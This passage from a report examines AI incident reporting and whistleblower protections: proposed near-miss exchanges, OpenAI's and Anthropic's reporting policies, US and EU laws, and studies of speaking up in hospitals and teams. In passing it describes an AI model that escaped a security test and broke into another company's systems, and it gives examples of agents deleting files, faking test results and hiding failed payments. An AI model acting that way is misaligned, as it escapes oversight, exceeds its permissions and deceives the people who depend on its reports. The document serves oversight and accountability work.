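The FAA can offer immunity because it controls the penalty. Operators generally have no license to lose, and in most cases no regulator would fine them for a careless approval. They fear punishment from their employer, so only the employer can offer them immunity. A contractor would need it from both the outsourcing firm and the client. Legal bans on retaliation may help, but they don't necessarily protect someone from discipline for the mistake they reported.

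Sharing reports is more valuable in AI than in many industries because thousands of companies may run the same model. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* notes that an attack on one system will often work on another, so a researcher might ideally report a flaw to a dozen organizations, but filling in the forms can take a day or more. A report can also prompt others to look for similar problems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a poorly contained security test. Developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

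### Who would run an ASRS for AI

Several groups have proposed a confidential system for sharing AI incidents and near misses between companies, but they disagree about who should run it. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a voluntary hub that the US government would manage and fund. People who report could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar federal hub.

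Industry has its own plan. On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model and says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. Under the draft, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it, members would:

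- report certain near misses, and incidents such as an agent's unauthorized access to another company's system;
- preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and permissions;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90.

SAFE is still a proposal, which the Open Secure AI Alliance lists as a request for comments. It also lacks two things that make ASRS work. The first is a formal safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is counting on companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about threats. The second is an equivalent of NASA. Accascina points out that governments would only be observers, and argues that individual reports should stay confidential while the lessons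 become public by default, so that companies outside the alliance don't keep making mistakes its members already understand.

A reader commented on Accascina's article that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything, but outsiders often can't see what an AI company's agents have done. A company that expects nobody to find out has less reason to report what happened.

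GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, order independent investigations of the serious ones, and test safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. California officials said that the breach in the OpenAI test, which affected the company Hugging Face, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reports under the EU's AI Act from legal liability, as aviation does.

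In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned a senior defense official to design the process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A requirement like this suits serious incidents that leave clear evidence. It is less useful for a near miss that only one operator noticed, because the company can't report it unless the operator mentions it.

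Most countries have even less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

SAFE and the White House process are also designed mainly for reports from organizations, whereas ASRS accepts a report from any mechanic or flight attendant. An operator whose company decides not to report a near miss would have no obvious way to report it through SAFE or the White House process.

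## Company policies and laws for reports that bypass the manager

An everyday reporting channel works only if the person who receives the report is willing to act, so it fails when the manager caused the problem, has decided to live with it, or has told the operator to drop the subject. The operator can then go to a compliance department, an anonymous line, or the board within the company, or to a government agency or the press outside it. Company policy mostly determines how the internal routes work, and the law mostly determines whether operators can use the external ones without losing their jobs.

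### The Right to Warn letter

No major AI developer had published a whistleblowing policy before October 2024. Earlier that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

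In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal conduct, were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.

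A month later, insiders said OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied this and published its policy a few months afterwards (Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from January 12. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it treats two kinds of report differently.

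| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Unsafe or misleading outputs, weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process |
| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion if possible, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| What happens | Investigators collect documents and interview people | Compliance asks experts whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
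| Deadlines | Acknowledgment within 2 business days, normally an update within 30 days | None stated, though Compliance tells the person when the review ends |

Most agent misbehavior belongs in the right-hand column, so a transcript reader who reports that an agent fakes its test results would get a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. OpenAI reasons that people can disagree about safety in good faith, which is fair, since a disputed launch is different from a theft. But the review covers who made the decision and what they knew, not whether they were right. If the manager who refused to act was entitled to decide and had read the report, the review could end there. Compliance can also take the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee.

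Managers have to listen, take concerns seriously, pass them on promptly and make it safe for people to speak when they are unsure. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone for raising a concern, and the company threatens to dismiss people who retaliate. Covering isolation is useful because many employees fear exclusion more than being fired. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a bad performance review is one of the easier ways to punish someone.

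OpenAI staff may go to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California attorney general, without telling the company first. But OpenAI lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, although its appendix for the European Union describes cases in which the law may protect going public.

According to a footnote, contractors should take some misconduct reports to their own employer first, unless the report involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The footnote is in the misconduct section, so it may not apply to safety concerns, but a rater at an outsourcing firm could easily think it does.

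### Can an employee rely on it?

AIWI had evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company its criticisms. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It found no right to appeal and no data on how well the system works.

It also argues that employees probably could not enforce the promises in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and their contracts typically preserve that power whatever a policy says. A dismissed employee may then be protected only by statute.

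AIWI warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research on federal whistleblower laws in which more than nine in ten cases of corporate retaliation involved people who had reported internally. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most people report internally first. If 90% of reports were internal, internal reporters would make up 90% of the retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

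The legal argument for caution is stronger. The US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI therefore advises people to see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

By January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI points out that the published policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other violations of law and company rules under unpublished policies.

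The RSP policy lets people report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though outside research partners can apparently use it too. Anthropic released an update internally in February 2026 and publicly on March 24. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who have noticed something odd but aren't ready to accuse anyone.

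If an agent deletes a customer's files, that probably doesn't breach the RSP, however serious the damage. An employee whose manager ignored the deletion would have to rely on the internal policy, and outsiders can't check its terms.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items in five categories. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. AIWI rates only how much a company makes public about its policy. At Level 0, outsiders know that a policy exists. At Level 1, they can read it. At Level 2, they can also see how well it works, such as how many reports came in and what happened to the people who made them.

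| Company | Institute's score, late 2025 (of 10) | Institute's score, July 2026 (of 10) | AIWI level, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not rated |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not rated |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not rated |

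The order of the top three means little. In July the institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, after giving it 10 in late 2025, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides for it. If the five categories count equally, as they appear to, restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy.

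Some scores rest partly on what companies told the institute in a survey. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so outsiders can't verify much of its score of 5.6. Missing information counts as zero, so a low score may reflect secrecy as much as poor protection. Meta says it is developing a way for employees to report catastrophic risks anonymously.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The institute's reviewers wrote that Meta had undermined its own policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

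In January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell whether the firing was retaliation, and colleagues deciding whether to object to something probably can't either.

### Anonymous reports that investigators can answer

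An ordinary anonymous note often fails because nobody can ask its author questions. If a reviewer writes only that "the billing agent is hiding failed payments", an investigator still needs to know which customers and which week. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. A two-way system gives the reviewer a private mailbox to answer questions anonymously. The company can also use it to tell the reviewer what it did in response to the report.

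OpenAI says it can't use metadata from the Integrity Line to identify people, but a report could still identify an operator who was the only one on duty. Anonymity works better for reports of patterns that many people could have seen.

Staff may not trust or even know about the channel. One insider told AIWI they weren't well informed about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said the company would automatically tell managers if someone took its training on internal whistleblowing, a practice a company could easily stop. These few anonymous comments can't show how common the problem is.

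### Publishing results, and reasons for secrecy

AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that firms should publish their reporting policies and the results. Readers could then see how many reports the company upheld, how many were anonymous, and how many people left after making one. These figures would give employees evidence that reporting changes something, the belief most closely linked to speaking up.

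Some companies in other industries already publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% did. A 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. This suggests that a company needn't be embarrassed by a high number of reports. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits, because well-run firms may both attract more reports and break fewer laws.

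The companies have said little about why they keep their policies private. In the institute's 2025 survey, xAI left the space for a reason blank, and Google pointed to its public code of conduct. In 2026, Meta answered that its staff can read the full policy and the public can read a summary. That explains why publishing the full policy may be unnecessary, but it doesn't explain what harm publishing would do.

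Transformer describes a broader fear among executives that protecting whistleblowers could make a company unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets. That is a reason to limit what people may disclose, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules. A company may also worry that a dismissed employee's lawyer will quote a published promise in court, though none of the companies has given this as its reason for keeping its rules private. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

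### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically, and it applies to developers of the most powerful models. They may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either of two things and tells the authorities:

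- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the act.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. AIWI noted that OpenAI does not commit in its policy to these updates or to the quarterly summaries for officers and directors that the act requires, although it may provide both in practice.

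"Covered employee" means someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who happens to see something alarming in another team's logs may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards they had sought. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

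The act leaves out many people who could see a danger, as its critics say, but "illusion" is an overstatement. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report suspected violations of law, including violations of SB 53. An ordinary engineer who reports that a developer has lied about its safety framework should therefore have some protection, but has much less when reporting a real danger that breaks no law.

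The threshold excludes nearly all the agent misbehavior in this report. A deleted database or a 13-hour outage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a harder case, the OpenAI model that escaped a security test and reached Hugging Face's systems. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government. The employee might argue that a model able to break into one company could cause a catastrophe elsewhere, but would be risking their job on whether a court agreed.

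### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. The original version also protected employees, including contractors and subcontractors, but lawmakers removed that section when they amended the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

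New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, matters more to operators. It once protected only current employees, and only if they reported an actual violation of law that endangered the public. Since January 2022, it has also covered former employees and independent contractors, as JD Supra explains. They now need only reasonably believe that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, and the law isn't limited to AI companies.

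The worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious. An operator whose manager has refused to act should therefore keep a copy of the message the manager rejected, if company rules allow it.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a state portal that accepts anonymous complaints. Her office named no company and invited reports from any worker with relevant inside knowledge (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)). The portal doesn't itself protect workers if their employer works out who sent a report.

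Illinois comes closer to California's approach. Its SB 315 protects covered employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, and requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, a year before developers must follow the act's rules on safety frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblower protections still differ greatly among the three states, though the law firm says the states' laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice. That may be true of safety disclosures.

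### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people in the public and private sectors who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including product safety and data protection. It also covers contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, job applicants and former employees. Someone with reasonable grounds for a report stays protected even if the report turns out to be wrong. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

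The EU's whistleblower directive lets people report straight to an authority. It also protects them if they go public in limited cases, such as when earlier reports produced no suitable action or when there is an imminent danger to the public. This is more protection than most American workers get. But the report must concern a possible breach of EU law, so what the AI Act prohibits or requires affects what people can safely report.

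The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. A company that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the company believes the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. Developers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner if someone has died.

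If an employer gave its overseers no authority to stop a high-risk agent, an operator could report that as a breach. However, ordinary agents that handle refunds or write code are usually not high-risk.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone planning to rely on these duties will need to check which timetable applies. Separately, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce this duty began a year later. The EU has also set up a secure online tool for reporting AI companies.

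### The proposed federal law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover people who work on AI. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger isn't illegal. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting.

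The bill would also protect internal reports and stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and explicitly included contractors. A draft of the Great American AI Act contains its own version of these protections.

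Congress had passed none of these by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defense bill the proposal's best chance of a vote. They are advocates, and Koch founded AIWI, but their main argument doesn't depend on trusting them. People tend to notice a particular AI danger before there is a law against it, so a rule that protects only reports of illegal conduct won't cover many of the earliest warnings.

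A broader standard would also protect some people whose reports are wrong, and companies would spend time answering them. Requiring a reasonable belief limits this burden, as does directing reports to officials, who can keep trade secrets confidential, instead of to the public.

### Two people see the same danger

Suppose a company that sells electric heaters buys a customer-service agent, and the agent tells customers they can safely run a heater from any extension cord. Doing so can start a fire, but suppose no law forbids the advice. An operator tells the manager, who decides not to change the agent until the winter sales are over. A contractor rating conversations for the laboratory that built the agent's model sees the same advice, and the project lead says it's the customer's problem.

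If both report the danger to a government agency and lose their jobs, their protection depends heavily on where they work:

| Rule | Operator at the heater company | Contractor at the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No. The company doesn't develop frontier models. | Almost certainly not. House fires are unlikely to meet the threshold, and the act covers only certain employees. |
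| New York's Section 740 | Probably, if the operator reasonably believes customers are in danger | Probably, if self-employed; unclear for an outsourcing firm's employee who reports on the client |
| EU directive | Only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law | The same |
| Proposed federal protections | Unclear, because the bill is aimed at people who work on AI | Yes under the defense amendment, if the danger is substantial and specific |

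In most American states, neither the laboratory's contractor nor the heater company's operator could count on legal protection. If the laboratory were OpenAI, the contractor could use its policy, which covers unsafe model behavior and forbids retaliation, though a court might not enforce it. The operator couldn't use that policy, because a customer's staff don't provide services to OpenAI.

The advice may be illegal after all, and the operator is poorly placed to judge. Consumer protection or product safety law might apply, and many whistleblower laws require only a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law. If a lawyer finds a plausible violation, the operator's warning could become protected. For technical doubts, insiders can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

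Even a law that applies usually helps only after the damage. Suppose losing the job would cost the operator 30 points, and a lawsuit has a 0.5 probability of recovering 20 of them. The expected loss is still

30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20

These numbers are invented, but they show why someone with a strong legal case might still stay silent.

The heater company could protect its operators better without waiting for Congress. It could promise in writing to protect anyone who reports a danger in good faith, whether or not the danger is illegal, and name someone outside the manager's chain of command to receive the report. The laboratory could require its outsourcing firms to make the same promise and forbid them from removing a contractor from a project for making a report.

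## What managers and training can change

Even with a good reporting form and a promise of immunity, a team lead can react badly when an operator mentions an odd log entry. Companies usually try to improve these conversations by getting managers to behave differently or by training staff to speak up. Researchers have tested both, mostly in hospitals, and their results suggest that a manager's behavior matters more than a short course.

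### What a surgeon says before a mistake

The largest effect comes from one of the smallest experiments, *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014). The researchers taught 55 medical students to burn and then cut on a surgical simulator. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon said things like "Your opinion is important" to 28 randomly chosen students, and things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time" to the other 27.

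The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning first. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, though even 30 would be large.

No students worked with a neutral surgeon, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. If discouragement caused most of it, a company with a limited budget would gain more by dealing with a few dismissive team leads than by teaching every team lead to be encouraging.

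The students had also just learned the correct order, so they knew the instruction was wrong. Operators seldom have such a clear rule. In the plank experiments, a hint that objections were unwelcome made no detectable difference, perhaps because a research assistant has much less authority than a senior surgeon.

A similar cue had a smaller effect in real operations. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026) studied a briefing called StOP? in three Swiss hospitals. At a natural break in the operation, the surgeon pauses for 30 to 90 seconds, explains the current status, the next objectives and possible problems, then invites questions or concerns. The researchers compared 165 operations before the hospitals introduced the briefing with 206 afterwards.

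Staff rated how freely they could have asked questions or raised issues, from 1 to 7. The average rose by 0.37 points for scrub technicians, 0.34 for anesthesia staff and 0.28 for circulators, who work away from the operating table. It didn't change for residents, the doctors in training, who had already rated themselves at about 6 and so had little room to improve. They may also have been reluctant to admit hesitating.

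The study only compared the hospitals before and after, so something else that changed in them could explain the gains. But anesthesia staff and circulators also felt considerably better informed, by 0.73 and 0.56 points. They can't easily see what the surgeon is doing, so a short explanation may help them recognize when something is wrong. Operators who see only part of an agent's work may benefit in the same way.

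### One-to-one meetings at Sandoz

Managers can't invite objections before every risky moment, so it would be more useful if they could make a team feel safer in general. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tested this at Sandoz, then the generic-drug division of Novartis. They describe their study as the first randomized trial of a way to increase psychological safety in a real organization.

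In September 2021, the company's leadership emailed the managers of about 1,000 teams, which the researchers had divided at random into three groups. Managers in the control group learned only that a study of meeting habits was under way. The company asked the others to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member for six weeks, and sent them one of two one-page guides:

- The needs guide advised managers to talk about what mattered to the employee in the long run, such as career hopes or work-life balance, and to let the employee choose a topic.
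- The tasks guide advised managers to find and remove whatever was getting in the way of the employee's best work, such as competing goals or technology problems.

Managers in these two groups also received reminders, but nobody made them follow the advice.

The researchers measured psychological safety in teams by averaging employees' agreement with two statements, one about feeling safe giving colleagues feedback and one about whether the team values differing views. They measured it for the organization as a whole with a separate survey that asked whether employees felt free to speak their mind without fear of negative consequences.

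The 2022 paper reported that the needs guide raised team safety by 1.82 points out of 100, or 2.2%. A later version, in a dissertation by Fernandez Castro, covers 544 teams with 4,349 employees and reports a gain of 1.69 points, or 2.0%. The table shows the later results as differences from the control group, with asterisks marking those unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Needs guide | Tasks guide |
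|---|---|---|
| Team safety, all teams | +1.7* | +0.8 |
| Team safety, lowest third at the start | +4.9* | +1.0 |
| Team safety, middle third | +0.6 | +2.9* |
| Team safety, highest third | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Free to speak one's mind in the organization | +0.1 | −1.2 |

An average gain of 1.7 points is small, and a manager probably wouldn't notice it. But it took the company only a few emails and some extra meetings. The team behind the trial argues in *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that companies don't always need expensive workshops and awareness campaigns, which seems fair.

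The trial doesn't establish that talking about needs works better than talking about tasks. The two guides' average effects differ by only 0.85 points, about the standard error of each estimate, so chance could easily explain the gap.

It is also unclear whether the needs guide worked by changing what people talked about. Employees in that group didn't report a detectable change in topics, whereas those in the tasks group reported discussing projects more. Calendar data from 144 teams suggest that managers with the needs guide met each employee about 0.4 more times a month. The average rose to almost two meetings a month, still far short of the weekly meetings the company had asked for. The extra time with the manager might have made the difference.

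### Who benefited, and what did not change

The needs guide seems to have helped most in teams with the lowest safety. It raised scores by 3.1 points in teams with junior managers but only 0.2 in teams with senior ones. Fernandez Castro suggests managers of teams with low safety should start with individual needs and move on to tasks once people feel safer.

These subgroup results are exploratory, and one of them changed between versions. In the 2022 version, the needs guide appeared to raise safety by 2.4 points in the middle third of teams, but the later analysis, which used somewhat different teams and controls, found an increase of 0.6 points. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025) write in the abstract of *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* that a focus on tasks is effective only at moderate levels of safety. The evidence doesn't support so definite a claim, and it isn't strong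 enough for a company to use it to choose a guide for each team.

A larger problem is that the survey may not distinguish between feeling safe and liking the manager. Before the trial, teams' safety scores correlated at 0.90 with their ratings of the manager's quality. The needs guide raised those ratings too, by 2.0 points. Employees may have been grateful for the attention and rated everything about the team a little higher.

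The researchers also didn't count how often anyone raised a concern. The closest survey question, about speaking one's mind, was the one on which scores didn't improve. This suggests that a kind team lead may make it easier for operators to mention an odd log entry within the team, but not to criticize an agent that a vice president likes.

The trial's public registration, *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2021), listed psychological safety, employee engagement and intentions to leave as main outcomes. The researchers registered the trial a month after the first emails went out, but before the final surveys. Engagement didn't detectably change, and neither did the number of people who moved to other teams. The gain in team psychological safety survived a statistical correction for testing several outcomes, so it is probably real, but it was modest,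 and several other results showed no change.

### An open door is not enough

Evidence from restaurants suggests that managers' behavior matters more than their claims to be open. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Employees spoke up more when their manager seemed open to input. In the follow-up, which accounted for how much people had spoken up before, openness still predicted speaking up, but an inspiring leadership style did not.

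Leadership had a modest effect, explaining an additional 6% of the differences in voice between people in the first study and 2% in the second. Detert and Burris suspect that the effect would be larger in jobs that are harder to leave, because a restaurant worker with a bad manager can often find similar work nearby. Many contracted raters and customer service staff would find that difficult.

A boss's openness was also more strongly linked to speaking up among shift managers whom the boss rated as better performers. If the same is true of operators, a welcoming team lead may hear mostly from the people they already think well of. To hear from the others, the lead will probably have to ask them directly.

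### Courses in speaking up

Training is easier to organize than changing managers, but its results are mixed. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practicing anesthesiologists in Boston. Thirty-five took it before a simulated emergency and 36 afterwards. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anesthesiologist, and the workshop made no detectable difference in any of the three cases.

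The trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose 30% of untrained doctors would have spoken up. With about 35 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the workshop raised that share to about 63%. The result is therefore evidence mainly against very large effects, like the one in the surgeon experiment.

In *Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment*, Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018) taught maternity nurses set phrases and rules for speaking up. One was CUS, which stands for "I'm concerned, I'm uncomfortable, this is a safety issue." Another was the two-challenge rule, which has a person repeat a concern if the first response is inadequate, then escalate it. Nurses who had the training scored no differently on speaking up from those who hadn't.

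Other trials were more encouraging. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) combined 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behavior but not their attitudes or confidence. Structured content, several teaching methods and enough time were important, so a 50-minute workshop may be too short.

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) examined 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in health care and found no consistent result. In one, anesthesiologists spoke up more after training, but the researchers had told them they would have opportunities to practice, so the simulation was more like an exam than a surprise at work. In another, junior doctors watched videos of senior doctors describing how they had once struggled to be assertive. The juniors' attitudes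 towards speaking up to seniors improved, but their behavior in a practical test didn't.

Nurses improved, compared with a control group, after watching videos in which their own senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses also discussed obstacles and wrote action plans, so the videos may not account for all of the improvement. Part of the improvement was in survey scores, which are easier to change than behavior. Still, these nurses learned how their own seniors said they would react, which a course in assertiveness can't teach.

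### From a question to a direct challenge

Hospitals borrowed much of this training from aviation. Crew resource management (CRM), the airlines' training in teamwork and challenging superiors, often includes a script for becoming more direct when a warning gets no response. One common version, PACE, has four steps, shown here with invented examples for an operator:

- Probe: "Is the agent supposed to delete those files?"
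- Alert: "It's deleting files that another team is using."
- Challenge: "We need to pause it now, or they'll lose their work."
- Emergency: "I'm pausing it."

The script addresses the habit of hinting. A junior person can start with a polite question but knows what to say if it fails. If everyone learns the same script, the listener should recognize the third step as a serious warning rather than rudeness. The fourth step works only if the operator has the authority to stop the agent.

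It is hard to measure how much CRM helps because few untrained airline crews remain for comparison. In *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (2022), Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues found that most of the pilots they surveyed had, as first officers, hesitated to share safety information or felt silenced after sharing it. Most also thought the captain sets the tone in the cockpit. Perkins and colleagues conclude that CRM doesn't adequately teach captains how to make it safe to speak, and needs a redesign.

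Their survey is good evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training hasn't eliminated silence, but not that it has failed. A pilot who hesitated once in a 20-year career could count towards the majority, and pilots without the training might have hesitated far more often. Cockpit transcripts show that speaking up doesn't always prevent a crash, so if juniors are given a script for speaking up, captains need to practice responding to it.

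### Why a cue can work better than a course

The anesthesiologists in Raemer's trial most often named uncertainty about the issue as an obstacle to speaking up. They also mentioned respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. People can learn what to say in a workshop, but not whether a particular surgeon wants to hear it that day. When the surgeon says "Your opinion is important", the student learns this just before having to decide whether to speak up. The statement affects both of the beliefs behind voice and silence, because it makes speaking up seem safer and more likely to change something.

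This explanation fits the evidence, but no trial has compared a leader's cue with a course. The surgeon experiment measured behavior soon after the cue, among medical students who had no working relationship to protect after the simulation. The cue's effect might have worn off by the following week. Experienced anesthesiologists may also have firmer habits than students, so a cue might change their behavior less.

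A cue like "your opinion is important" can also lose its effect. An operator who hears it every morning but sees every concern ignored will soon treat it as a slogan.

### When an AI speaks for junior staff

Criticizing an AI agent can offend the person who chose it, wrote its instructions or promised a director that it would work, even though the software itself can't take offense. Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, advise dealing with team dynamics before they cause costly errors and cycles of dysfunction. The advice is sensible, but the trials described here didn't test it on teams that use AI.

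*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with groups in which junior members disagreed with more senior ones. Some groups had no help, some had an AI that offered counterarguments, and some had an AI that expressed the juniors' views for them.

The last arrangement was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt least safe under it. Their average rating of psychological safety was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI help and 4.08 with the AI's counterarguments. Seniors felt equally safe throughout. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Many juniors felt that the group had dismissed or overlooked their views.

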